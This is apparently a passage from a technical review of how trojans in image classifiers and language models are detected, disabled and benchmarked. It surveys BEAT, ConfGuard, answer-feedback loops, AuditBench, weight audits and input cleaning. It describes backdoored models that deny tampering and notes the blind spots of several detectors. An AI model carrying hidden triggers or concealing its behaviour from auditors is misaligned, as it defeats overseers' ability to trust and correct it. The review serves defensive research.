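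That can fail when the trigger is a sentence structure, since adding the probe changes the structure of the whole prompt. BEAT's AUROC dropped to 0.937 on such a trojan, and using three probes raised it to 0.965. A larger gap is that BEAT misses triggers that don't affect the model's refusals. If a trigger only makes a model write insecure code, for example, the answers to the probe stay the same. BEAT would also have trouble with a trigger outside the user's prompt. A date in the service's standing instructions would be present both when BEAT sends the probe alone and when it sends the probe with the user's prompt, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

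BEAT also detects jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get an untampered model to ignore its safety training. Its average AUROC on these was above 0.96. This is useful for a service that wants to block harmful requests, but it means an alarm from BEAT is weak evidence that the model contains a trojan.

### ConfGuard: is the model reciting?

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the answer instead of the prompt. It requires more access than BEAT does, because it needs the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. Many commercial APIs return these probabilities, but an ordinary chat window does not.

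The method applies to trojans that always produce the same text, such as a command that downloads and runs a script. During training, the attacker's text appears thousands of times and each ordinary answer only a few times, so the model memorizes the attacker's text. When the trigger appears, the model outputs that text and assigns every token a probability close to 1. In an ordinary answer, the probability drops at points where several continuations are reasonable.

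ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. A token below that level resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds ten, ConfGuard flags the answer and stops the model. Suppose an ordinary answer has six tokens above 0.99, then one at 0.7, then four more above 0.99. The count reaches six, resets to zero and then reaches four, so ConfGuard does not flag the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of chat conversations. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. The table shows the share of triggered prompts caught, then the share of clean prompts flagged by mistake, both averaged over the five triggers.

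| Model | Social reasoning questions | General knowledge questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 99.3% / 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 94.1% / 18.6% | 98.8% / 6.0% |
| Deepseek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 97.7% / 8.7% | 99.7% / 3.8% |

At the false positive rate Wang and colleagues report, a chat service would stop about one ordinary answer in twenty, though they describe the rate as negligible in most cases. The highest average rate, 18.6%, was for Qwen on general knowledge questions. They suspect that Qwen's training data included these questions or similar ones, which would make its confidence in the answers unusually high. If so, ConfGuard will tend to raise false alarms whenever a model correctly recites memorised text, such as a standard licence or a famous poem. The tests also covered at most 50 tokens of each answer, and a longer answer has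 more places where a run of high-confidence tokens could occur without a trojan.

ConfGuard adds almost no delay. An answer took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 seconds without it, whereas BEAT needs ten extra short answers for each prompt.

BEAT and ConfGuard detect different trojans. A trojan that removes a model's refusals gives ConfGuard no fixed text to detect, because the model writes something different for each request. BEAT may miss a trojan that makes the model recite a fixed command, since the model can still refuse BEAT's probe. Both methods would probably miss the trojan in *Sleeper Agents*, which doesn't change the model's refusals or make it recite a fixed text. Apart from GPT-3.5-turbo, both groups of researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

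### Feeding a model's answers back to it

Both filters work only once a user sends the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, August 2026) proposes a text-only test that takes little compute and can be run beforehand on a newly downloaded model. The inspector sends an everyday prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and continues for up to ten steps or until an answer looks malicious. Each step is a new conversation, so the model sees only its last answer.

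Hasan and Hossain tried 20 starting prompts on six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and on a trojaned version of each. For comparison, they also sent each starting prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

| Result | Answers fed back | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models flagged | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that exposed a trojan | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
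| Clean models flagged | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that gave a false alarm | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Repeating a prompt worked only with "I lost my credentials can you help", which triggered the trojan in the Mistral model every time. Feeding a model's answers back to it exposed trojans from much less promising starting prompts, including a question about the weather and one about making coffee.

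Feeding each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt can lead it to the trigger. When an answer takes the place of the user's message, the model tends to continue with something a user might write. Because 80% of the user messages in the trojaned models' fine-tuning data were trojan triggers, after a few steps the model writes a trigger itself, and on the next step it responds to it. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the trojaned Mistral model asked for database credentials at step 8 and gave a malicious output at step 9.

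This explanation also limits what the results show, because it implies that a model that has seen few triggers among its user messages is much less likely to write one. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, and that they did not test their method at such rates.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one, the model mentioned surveillance cameras in a list of uses for image recognition, and in the other it made up a science fiction story about surveillance. The method searched for malicious outputs by keyword, so it could not distinguish such mentions from a real attack. Only one chain flagged the trojaned Llama-3.2. It began with "What is AI?" and also set off the surveillance category. That detection may therefore be the same mistake, in which case the method found four trojans, not five.

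Using many starting prompts helps to find a trojan but also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each chain has a probability π of exposing the trojan, and the chains are independent, the chance that at least one of N chains succeeds is

1 − (1 − π)ᴺ

With π = 0.05 and N = 20, this is 64%. The same formula applies to false alarms, so at the observed rate of 2 in 120, an inspector who runs 20 chains on a clean model has a 29% chance of getting at least one. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still flagged the same five trojaned models, with 60% fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking at the results, so it needs to be tested on other models.

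### Looking for the target, or offering a second trigger

Hasan and Hossain also review two model-level methods with much better scores. BAIT, from 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first token, then repeatedly adds a next token to which the model assigns high probability across many harmless prompts. If the model has memorised a fixed text, each token in that text makes the next one highly probable, even without the trigger. BAIT's AUROC averaged 0.98 on 153 language models. It needs the token probabilities and, like ConfGuard, relies on memorisation, so a trojan that only removes refusals should be much harder to find this way.

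ICLScan, also from 2025, needs only 10 to 20 queries. The inspector writes a prompt containing worked examples. Most are normal, but in a small share, a made-up trigger leads to the kind of harmful output that the inspector suspects. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples. A trojaned model already responds to another trigger in this way, so it learns the new one easily. The AUROC was close to 1. However, the inspector has to know what kind of output the attacker chose, and the method cannot find trojans whose output changes with the request.

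### Asking another model, or the model itself

Another language model can do much of this work. In their review of earlier work, Hughes and colleagues cite Petri, a tool that has a trusted model question the suspect one and examine its answers. The trusted model can invent thousands of situations, change the date, play different users and follow up on odd replies. However, even long questioning will not expose the trojan unless one of the questions contains the trigger.

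*AuditBench* (2026) measures how well such auditors do. It has 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to the user too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers built an investigator agent and gave it different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not improve the agent's results, so a tool that scores well in isolation may not help an agent conduct an audit. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

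These results probably overstate how well an auditor would find a trojan, because a trojan shows up only in conversations that contain its trigger, while excessive deference can show up in any conversation.

The simplest approach is to ask the suspect model whether someone has tampered with it. Hughes and colleagues note that some compromised models will confess when questioned in the right way. The models in *AuditBench* do not confess when asked directly because they were trained not to, and more thorough training of this kind made them harder to audit. A confession gives the inspector a useful lead to test, but a denial is very weak evidence because an attacker who can plant a trojan can also train the model to deny it.

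Asking a model to explain a particular answer may reveal more. Hasan and Hossain describe a 2025 study by Ge and colleagues, who asked trojaned models to explain their answers to clean and triggered inputs. The explanations for clean inputs were mostly logical, while those for triggered inputs were often confused. In about 17% of the triggered cases, the model named the trigger word as the reason for its answer. A detector based on these differences separated clean from triggered inputs with up to 98.8% accuracy. This helps find the trigger in a suspicious prompt that a filter has already caught, but it does not help an inspector who has no triggered prompt.

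A related method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, makes the model reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning supports the final answer. It caught 79% to 95% of triggered inputs in its tests, but its false positive rate reached 60% on mathematics problems.

### What access to the weights adds

Hughes and colleagues give the inspector the weights and a description of the harm to look for, but no training data and no clean copy of the model. Their most successful search doesn't need the weights. It puts each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the harmful behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million queries per model, which a customer could in principle send through an API.

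The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. This task was easier than finding an unknown trigger, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and placed every candidate where the real trigger belonged. The results show that an inspector can often recognise the trigger once it is on the list. The tests did not cover how to find the trigger in the first place, which is the harder problem when it is a phrase of several words.

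Even a trigger on the list can be hard to pick out, because random tokens can have similar effects. In one trojaned Llama model, the median random token got the model to answer 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a model, though careless safety training could also make a model easy to jailbreak.

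Some trojans can be triggered by phrases the attacker did not intend, which makes the search easier. A Llama model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an attack success rate of up to 97%. An inspector could therefore find a working trigger without guessing the intended one.

An inspector with direct access to the weights can use gradients to search for a trigger, but the gradient-based searches in *ToxScreen* never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings of text that make the model misbehave whether or not it contains a trojan.

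The weights were more useful for telling the two apart. Hughes and colleagues take a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal refusal signal responds to a prompt, and compute how a small change in the prompt x affects the dependence of B on the weights θ:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

The largest singular value of M, σ₁, summarises the strength of this link. It is large when the model refuses a prompt in the usual way. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes σ₁ drop, while most jailbreaks leave it closer to normal. The test uses the ratio of σ₁ with the candidate trigger to σ₁ without it. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70, so it is unclear how well the test would work with a cut-off fixed in advance.

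Hughes and colleagues also suggest a check that needs only the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the scores of trojaned models differed by up to 10% from those of clean models with matching training. On three other tests, the scores differed by at most about 2.5%. But an inspector without a clean model for comparison would not know what score to expect.

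An inspector can also use the weights to recover what the model has memorised. According to Hughes and colleagues, the method in *The Trigger in the Haystack* extracts poisoned training examples from the model, so the inspector does not have to guess the trigger. They add that the method assumes every triggered prompt starts with the same fixed phrase, and does not extend to triggers that change position or are spread through the text.

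The most recent work looks for signs of tampering in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons is enough to give a capable agent a trojan. Pogorelec notes that such an agent behaves normally in standard safety tests. For the underlying study, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Microsoft's researchers gave two AI agents 114 edited and 103 clean sets of weights. The agents had up to two hours to judge each set "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

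| Auditor | Weights | Tampered | Clean | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

In this test, a verdict of "tampered" was reliable, since each auditor wrongly flagged at most two of the 103 clean models. Opus's "clean" verdicts were unreliable because about a third of them (47 of 143) were for edited models. Astra never gave a "clean" verdict.

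The researchers then built a simple classifier from five measurements of unusual weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. However, they designed three of the measurements using their knowledge of how the edits work, and they tested only one family of edits. Other ways of planting a trojan may change the weights differently. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example, spreads its changes widely over the weights.

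These results matter for the user Hasan and Hossain imagine, who has a model on disk but lacks the skill to inspect it. An AI agent can now supply some of that skill, so this user may learn more from auditing the weights than from typing prompts. A customer who can only reach the model through an API cannot audit its weights.

Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, who warns that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. The comparison shows whether anyone has changed the model since its developer released it, but it cannot reveal a trojan that was already in the original. *Lazare, veni foras* makes the same point about digital signatures, which show who signed a model but not whether it is safe.

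## Can a trojan be removed or disabled without access to the weights?

An owner who can only query a model cannot remove a trojan from it, but can often stop the trojan from taking effect. With image classifiers, the owner can clean each image before passing it to the model, or train a replacement on the suspect model's outputs. Both approaches fail on some triggers, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how well either approach has worked.

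Researchers use "patching" for three things, and only the first requires access to the model's weights. A developer can change the weights so that the trigger no longer works. A service can alter the model's inputs or outputs. An owner can also replace the model with a newly trained one.

### Repairing the weights with reconstructed triggers

DeepInspect, which reconstructs triggers with a generator, also has a repair step. Chen and colleagues add generated triggers to 15% of their artificial images, keep the correct labels, and train the model on these images and the ordinary ones for ten more passes through the data. This trains the model to classify a stop sign with the trigger on it as a stop sign.

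The repair cut the attack success rate in five trojaned classifiers from 97.4–100% to 7.4–9.7%. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most one percentage point. With real clean images, the attack success rate could fall to about 3%.

The repaired models also passed DeepInspect's own detection test, but Chen and colleagues are too generous in concluding that they are safe to deploy. Two of the models sort faces into 2,622 classes, so a trigger with no effect would almost never produce the target label. After the repair, the trigger still produced that label for about 9% of images, and an attacker could try several photographs.

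DeepInspect repairs a model by retraining it, which requires the weights. An API customer could at most send the reconstructed triggers to the vendor and ask for a repair, which is little help if the vendor planted the trojan.

### Refusing triggered inputs

Dong and colleagues point out that retraining is impossible in the black-box setting, and suggest refusing triggered inputs instead. Their strategy applies once B3D has found a trojan and reconstructed a trigger for it. The service adds the reconstructed trigger to each incoming image x, which gives x', and compares the model's probabilities for the two:

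S(x) = Σ f(x)ᵢ · ln( f(x)ᵢ / f(x')ᵢ )

The sum runs over the classes i. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The service rejects the image if S is small, because adding another trigger to an image that already has one changes the probabilities little.

Suppose a model gives a clean stop sign the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", and the reconstructed trigger changes them to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). S is then about 4.0. If the sign already carries the attacker's trigger, the reconstructed trigger might change the probabilities only from (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which makes S about 0.004.

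The AUROC for telling triggered images from clean ones was 0.996 on CIFAR-10, 0.995 on German traffic signs and 0.981 on ImageNet. STRIP, which blends images together, scored 0.933, 0.494 and 0.713 on the same datasets.

The service may wrongly refuse clean images of the target class. The model labels a genuine speed limit sign "speed limit" with or without the trigger, so S may be low, as it is for triggered images. If the two groups scored the same, the AUROC on CIFAR-10's ten classes could not exceed 0.95. The actual AUROC is higher, which suggests that small differences in confidence still separate the groups, or that the test left out clean images of the target class.

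The strategy needs class probabilities and one extra query per image. It also gives no answer for a triggered image, which may be acceptable for a photo service but not for a car approaching a stop sign.

### Cleaning the image

Input cleaning is meant to destroy the trigger but leave the rest of the picture recognisable, so that the model predicts the correct label. The simplest methods blur the image, or shrink it and pad it back to its original size at a random position. Both are fast, but the right strength depends on the trigger. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reported that a weak blur cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 2.3% on CIFAR-10. On larger photographs of faces, the same blur had no effect on the trigger, and a stronger one left the rate at 85.4%. The stronger blur also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.8% to 52.5%.

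*Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) presents NEO, which first looks for the trigger by covering one part of the image at a time and checking whether the model's prediction changes. If covering a region changes the label from "speed limit" to "stop", that region probably holds the trigger, and the new label is probably correct. NEO covers the region without trying to redraw what was behind it.

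The search works only if the cover hides enough of the trigger. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of attacks and defences, found that for most attacks NEO caught less than 30% of triggered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, though it did better on larger triggers. Sun and colleagues add that a large image has too many possible regions to try, and that part of an irregular trigger may remain visible and still work.

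#### Mask and Restore

Sun and colleagues speed up the search with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing parts of a picture. Their method needs only the suspect model's predicted labels, and no clean images.

1. Divide the image into a 14×14 grid of patches. Hide a random 75% of them, let the autoencoder fill them in, and ask the suspect model for a label. Do this 25 times.
2. Give each patch two scores. One measures how much the patch differs from its restoration, since the autoencoder is unlikely to redraw a Post-it note that it cannot see. The other is the share of the 25 attempts in which the patch was hidden and the label changed.
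3. Refine each set of scores in ten rounds. In each round, hide a group of suspicious patches, preferably neighbours. Raise their scores if the label changes, and lower them if it doesn't.
4. Average the two scores, replace the most suspicious patches with restored ones, and classify the result. The method replaces at most a quarter of the patches.

The refinement matters because the first scores are noisy. Suppose the trigger fits inside one patch, which is hidden in about 19 of the 25 attempts, and the label changes whenever that patch is hidden. The patch then has a label score of 19/25, or 0.76. But a patch without the trigger is also hidden in about 14 of those 19 attempts, so it scores 14/25, or 0.56.

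On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.9% to 91.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 93.3% to 92.7%. Input-specific triggers were harder to disable and still worked on 13.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 27.4% of German traffic signs.

Accuracy falls much more when the images are more detailed and there are more classes. On 100 classes of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%. A clean model for the same 100 classes lost 13 percentage points, although Sun and colleagues describe the effect on clean models as minimal. An owner who cleans every image as a precaution would lose this accuracy even if there were no trojan.

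#### ZIP and diffusion cleaning

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, by Shi, Du and colleagues, presents ZIP, a method that doesn't need to look for the trigger. ZIP transforms the whole image, for example by blurring it, to destroy the trigger. It then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps.

An older method, DiffPure, adds noise to the image instead of blurring it, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Sun and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.0% to about 16%. It was so slow that they tested it on only 500 images. DiffPure was designed to remove changes too small to see, which may explain why visible patches often survive. It can also alter small details, which is a serious drawback in face recognition.

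*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025; a different team from DeepInspect's) compared several cleaning methods on the same CIFAR-10 models. The table shows the attack success rate after cleaning, with the patch model's clean accuracy in the last row.

| Trigger | No cleaning | Shrink and pad | Mask and Restore | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 19.1% |
| Same patch, label-consistent attack | 96.0% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 90.1% |
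| Faint drawing over the whole image | 100% | 5.9% | 84.8% | 3.7% |
| Warp | 100% | 34.8% | 99.9% | 7.6% |
| Rotation to a set angle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 91.2% | 84.5% | 89.5% | 82.0% |

Mask and Restore works on patches but not on triggers that cover the whole image, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. ZIP worked against the faint drawing and the warp on CIFAR-10, but it lowered clean accuracy by nine points. On larger ImageNet photographs, the faint drawing still worked 93% of the time after ZIP. None of the three methods undoes a rotation.

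The first two rows use the same patch, but it still worked after ZIP far more often in the label-consistent attack, where the poisoned training images kept their correct labels. The model had probably learned to respond even to a damaged version of the patch. An owner therefore cannot tell whether cleaning has worked by looking at the cleaned image.

#### Recent cleaning methods

More recent work tries to make cleaning more selective. *BDFirewall* (2025) criticises earlier black-box methods as incomplete and resource-intensive, and cleans in stages suited to different types of trigger. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) guides the restoration with tags describing the picture, so that the rebuilt image keeps its meaning.

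*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines NEO's idea with better tools. Its method, TRIM, divides the picture into natural regions such as objects and textures, then redraws one region at a time and queries the model after each change. Finally, it redraws every region that changed the label and classifies the result. TRIM skips regions larger than a quarter of the picture because removing the main object would also change the label.

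Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. Input-specific triggers still worked 16.3% of the time. Despite the paper's title, the main comparison used 3×3-pixel triggers, so TRIM's good result for blends is weak evidence of how it would handle a faint pattern over the whole picture. TRIM can also miss two triggers in the same image, since the label stays the same when only one is removed.

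Redrawing one region of a larger photograph with a diffusion model takes about 5.9 seconds, and each photograph has about 50 regions. Filling the region from neighbouring pixels instead takes 0.02 seconds. TRIM also stores regions it has already examined, but after 1,000 ImageNet photographs it still had to redraw 28% of regions.

### REFINE: redrawing the image and shuffling the labels

The model must still recognise what a cleaned image shows, such as a stop sign, which limits how much cleaning can change it. REFINE avoids this limit by giving the model's labels new meanings.

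The owner first shuffles the labels, for example so that "warning" from the model now means "stop". Next, the owner trains a network T to redraw each image so that the suspect model f gives the new label. The final answer is

y = M(f(T(x)))

where M translates the label back. A stop sign comes out of T as a pattern that no person would recognise, but that the model calls "warning".

T learns only from clean images, using the suspect model's own predictions as labels, so its training does not reward preserving a trigger. Without the shuffling, a patch trigger still worked on 70.8% of images, compared with 0.7% for the full method. On CIFAR-10, the full method kept the attack success rate below 2% for all seven trojans in the main test, including the warp and the rotation.

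The standard version of REFINE needs the suspect model's gradients, because the training error has to pass back through f to reach T. For a black-box model, Chen, Shao and colleagues first train a copy, fₛ, to give the same probabilities as the suspect on a set D of unlabelled images. The copy's training minimises

(1/|D|) Σ [f(x) − fₛ(x)]²

This version trains T with the copy's gradients, then puts T in front of the original model. It needs the original model's scores but not its gradients.

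REFINE needs a lot of clean images. In the white-box version, using only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set (5,000 images) reduced clean accuracy from 91.2% to 78.0%. Training T took about 37 minutes on one graphics card. After that, T added almost no delay, and the model and T together classified 10,000 images in 6.3 seconds.

### Training a replacement from the model's answers

The copy that REFINE trains could also replace the suspect model. In this technique, called distillation, the owner sends clean images to the suspect model and trains a new model to reproduce its answers. If none of the images contains the trigger, the new model is unlikely to learn the trojan, because its training data includes no examples of the trojan's behavior.

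Chen, Shao and colleagues measured whether the trojans carried over. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then the attack success rate.

| Trojan | Suspect model | Copy | Suspect model with REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90.6% / 100% | 91.2% / 1.2% | 88.2% / 0.4% |
| Faint drawing | 91.1% / 96.9% | 90.7% / 2.2% | 87.8% / 0.2% |
| Warp | 91.5% / 99.9% | 90.9% / 99.8% | 87.4% / 0.04% |
| Patch with simulated physical changes | 93.6% / 100% | 92.2% / 2.6% | 89.8% / 2.2% |
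| Rotation | 93.2% / 99.9% | 92.8% / 4.3% | 89.2% / 3.7% |
| Label-consistent | 92.0% / 93.1% | 91.5% / 1.1% | 88.7% / 1.1% |
| Adaptive patch | 90.2% / 100% | 90.4% / 1.6% | 87.9% / 0.4% |

Six of the seven trojans barely carried over to the copy. In those cases, the copy alone was better than REFINE, because it was two to four points more accurate and almost as safe. The copy's owner also has its weights, so they can inspect or repair it with white-box methods.

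The warp trojan carried over almost completely, and the paper does not explain why. Some ordinary photographs may be distorted in a way that slightly activates the trojan, so the copy learns it from the suspect's probabilities. This is a single result and could also be a mistake in the test. REFINE stopped the warp, so an owner worried about this kind of trigger has a reason to use both defenses.

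Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pang and colleagues, which also found that distillation could remove trojans using unlabelled images, even ones unlike the original training data.

A meaning-based trigger, such as a red shirt, would be harder to keep out of the copy's training data. An ordinary collection of photographs will contain red shirts, and the copy will learn the suspect model's wrong answers to them. The copy also learns the suspect model's ordinary mistakes. To train a copy, the owner needs many images, at least one query for each, and a vendor who allows this.

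### Rewriting prompts and comparing answers

A service built on a language model can use a second model to rewrite each prompt before it reaches the suspect model. This should remove a trigger that is a rare word or an odd marker, such as DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. But it won't reliably remove a trigger that is part of the prompt's meaning. If a prompt asks about Joe Biden or gives the year as 2024, a faithful rewrite will too. Rewriting can also spoil a legitimate request that depends on exact wording, such as a question about a line of code.

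The service can instead send the same prompt to both models and compare their answers. This works best on prompts where good answers should agree. If one model refuses to write malware and the other complies, the service can withhold the answer. But correct programs for the same task may look very different, so a comparison could easily miss a security hole in one program. If the second model is good enough to judge every answer, the owner might as well use it in place of the suspect model.

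The second model also has to be free of the same trojan. Two developers who collect text from the same websites could both train the trojan into their models, since a few poisoned documents are enough even in a large training set.

Image cleaning also applies to models that accept both pictures and text, but it has the same weaknesses. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a captioning model with a trojan that, in one example, made it describe two dogs as two cats. ZIP weakened the trojan but did not stop it, and patches were especially likely to survive.

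### Weighing the cost without knowing the trigger

All the attack success rates above come from researchers who planted the trojan and could test the cleaned model with the real trigger. An owner can measure the loss of accuracy and the extra delay, but usually doesn't have the trigger. Testing with a reconstructed trigger helps only partly, because a method that blocks it may still fail to block the real one.

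The loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit. ZIP's nine-point loss on CIFAR-10 would mean about 90,000 extra mistakes a day for a service that receives a million clean inputs daily. Cleaning only the images that an input-level detector flags would reduce this to about 4,500, assuming a false positive rate of 5% and that the flagged images are typical. But any triggered image that the detector missed would reach the model uncleaned.

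An attacker who expects REFINE may also train a trojan to survive it. When Chen, Shao and colleagues tried this, the attack success rate was still only about 1%. They attribute this to the fact that the owner can choose a different shuffle and train a different T. They acknowledge that a better attack might succeed, because REFINE has no theoretical guarantee. Their theorem sets an upper limit on how far redrawing an image can shift the model's predictions, but does not show that the shift will be large enough to disable a trojan. Theorists have proved that an owner can remove certain trojans without detecting them, but those proofs do not cover the methods described here.

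## How are trojan detectors tested, and what do their scores show?

Researchers usually test a detector on models they trained themselves, some clean and some trojaned, and measure how well it tells the two apart. Most published detectors do well on these tests, but their scores often fall when someone else chooses the trojans. Even a near-perfect score doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise among ordinary models, most of which are probably clean.

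### The standard experiment

Researchers pick a dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and train perhaps 30 clean models and 30 trojaned ones for each kind of trojan. They check that every trojan works and that the trojaned models are still accurate on clean images. The detector then scores each model without any information about which group it belongs to. The researchers compare the scores with the models' true groups, usually by calculating the AUROC.

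Huang and colleagues tested BProm on nine attacks from a public code collection, using settings at which each trojan worked on at least 98% of triggered images. They also ran ten other defences with default settings.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each group trains its own models. Neural Cleanse, for example, was close to chance on Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 patch trojans but did well on Dong and colleagues' models. Huang and colleagues compare BProm's AUROC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 with 0.92 for MNTD. The MNTD figure matches the one its developers reported, so the two detectors were probably tested on different models.

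### Choices that affect the score

The type of trigger alone can determine whether a detector does well. AEVA, for example, does well on small patches but not on warps. Tests on patches alone would not reveal this weakness.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. A higher rate usually makes the trojan more reliable and can make it easier to detect.

Simple datasets are popular because models train quickly on them, but they can be misleading. For example, some trigger patches are large enough to change the shape of a handwritten digit. Datasets with many classes require more computation from a detector that searches each label in turn, which must run 100 times as many searches for 1,000 classes as for ten.

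Architecture matters most for detectors such as MNTD, which learn from example models. They can fail on unfamiliar architectures, and a test that uses only one architecture would not reveal this.

AUROC does not depend on the detection threshold, so the threshold is easy to overlook. DeBackdoor ranked the LIRA models perfectly, but at its usual threshold it would have missed many of the trojaned ones. A researcher who knows which models are trojaned can find a threshold that fits, but a buyer with one suspect model has to set it in advance.

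### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Competitions test every detector on the same models. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the AI conference NeurIPS, used 2,000 clean and trojaned models. They included small networks for handwritten digits, larger ones for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and vision transformers for German traffic signs. The trojans used patch or blended triggers. A later edition, in 2023, used language models.

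Popovic and colleagues describe three tasks:

- **Detection.** Decide whether each model contains a trojan. The measure is AUROC.
- **Target label prediction.** Name the label that the trojan produces. The measure is the share of correct answers.
- **Trigger synthesis.** Reconstruct the trigger. One measure is the area that the reconstructed and planted triggers share, divided by the total area they cover together.

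The third task penalizes small errors in position. If the planted trigger is a 4×4 square and the reconstruction is the same square shifted one pixel to the right, they share 12 pixels and together cover 20. The score is 12/20, or 0.6, even if both triggers activate the trojan equally well.

Contestants had far more access than a black-box inspector. They could read each model's weights, and they had a training set of clean and trojaned models. The highest-scoring entry recorded the weights of 1,000 training models and used them to train a classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones.

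Popovic and colleagues later ran DeBackdoor on the challenge's models. Using only queries, it outperformed all 39 entries on all three tasks. It also outperformed AEVA and B3D, which work under the same restrictions, and MNTD, Neural Cleanse and ABS (a white-box method), which use more information.

The DeBackdoor paper argues that the other methods rely on assumptions that don't hold for the challenge's trojans, not that access to the weights or to example models is a handicap. ABS assumes that a small group of neurons has learned the trigger. Neural Cleanse assumes that one label needs a much smaller trigger than the rest. MNTD assumes that the trojaned models it trains on resemble the ones it will inspect. According to the paper, DeBackdoor assumes only that the trigger usually works.

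The DeBackdoor paper attributes the method's advantage over AEVA and B3D to its smoothed success rate and simulated annealing. It supports this with tests on some of the challenge's models, in which detection got worse when the success rate was less smooth and improved when the search ran for more steps.

The challenge also suited DeBackdoor, which has templates for patches and blends, the only trigger types the challenge used. The comparison wasn't blind either, because Popovic and colleagues knew which models in a subset of the challenge had trojans and chose DeBackdoor's main settings by measuring AUROC on that subset.

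Even so, the result is good evidence that queries can be enough to detect a trojan when the inspector knows which kinds of trigger to look for. For each dataset and trigger type, the test compared 125 clean models with 62 trojaned ones, more models than most papers use. The AUROC was 1.0 for every combination except patches on handwritten digits.

DeBackdoor scored lower in a separate test on traffic signs, with trojans that affect a single source class. It caught 76% of the models with blended triggers and 74% of those with photo-filter triggers. FreeEagle, a white-box detector, caught 84% of the models with filter triggers. Most of the figures for rival detectors in this comparison came from the paper that introduced FreeEagle.

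### Classifiers that read the weights

The winning entry is a detector that never runs the suspect model. A classifier of this kind by Huster and colleagues does well on competition data. It learns from the weights of many clean and trojaned models, so it needs white-box access and a large set of example models.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple detector that lists all of a model's weights in one long row, then looks for a weighted sum of them that is high for trojaned models and low for clean ones. Reordering a network's neurons changes the row without changing how the network behaves. Sorting the weights first removes these differences in order and improves detection.

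This approach suits competitions because the organisers train the hidden models in the same way as the training models, so the differences that mark trojaned weights in one set should also appear in the other. Someone who buys a model from an unknown supplier has no matching set of example models, and a customer who uses an API cannot read the weights at all. Reese and colleagues also found that the approach works less well with larger models and fewer examples.

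MNTD is a rough black-box equivalent, but it too needs example models that resemble the suspect.

### TrojAI

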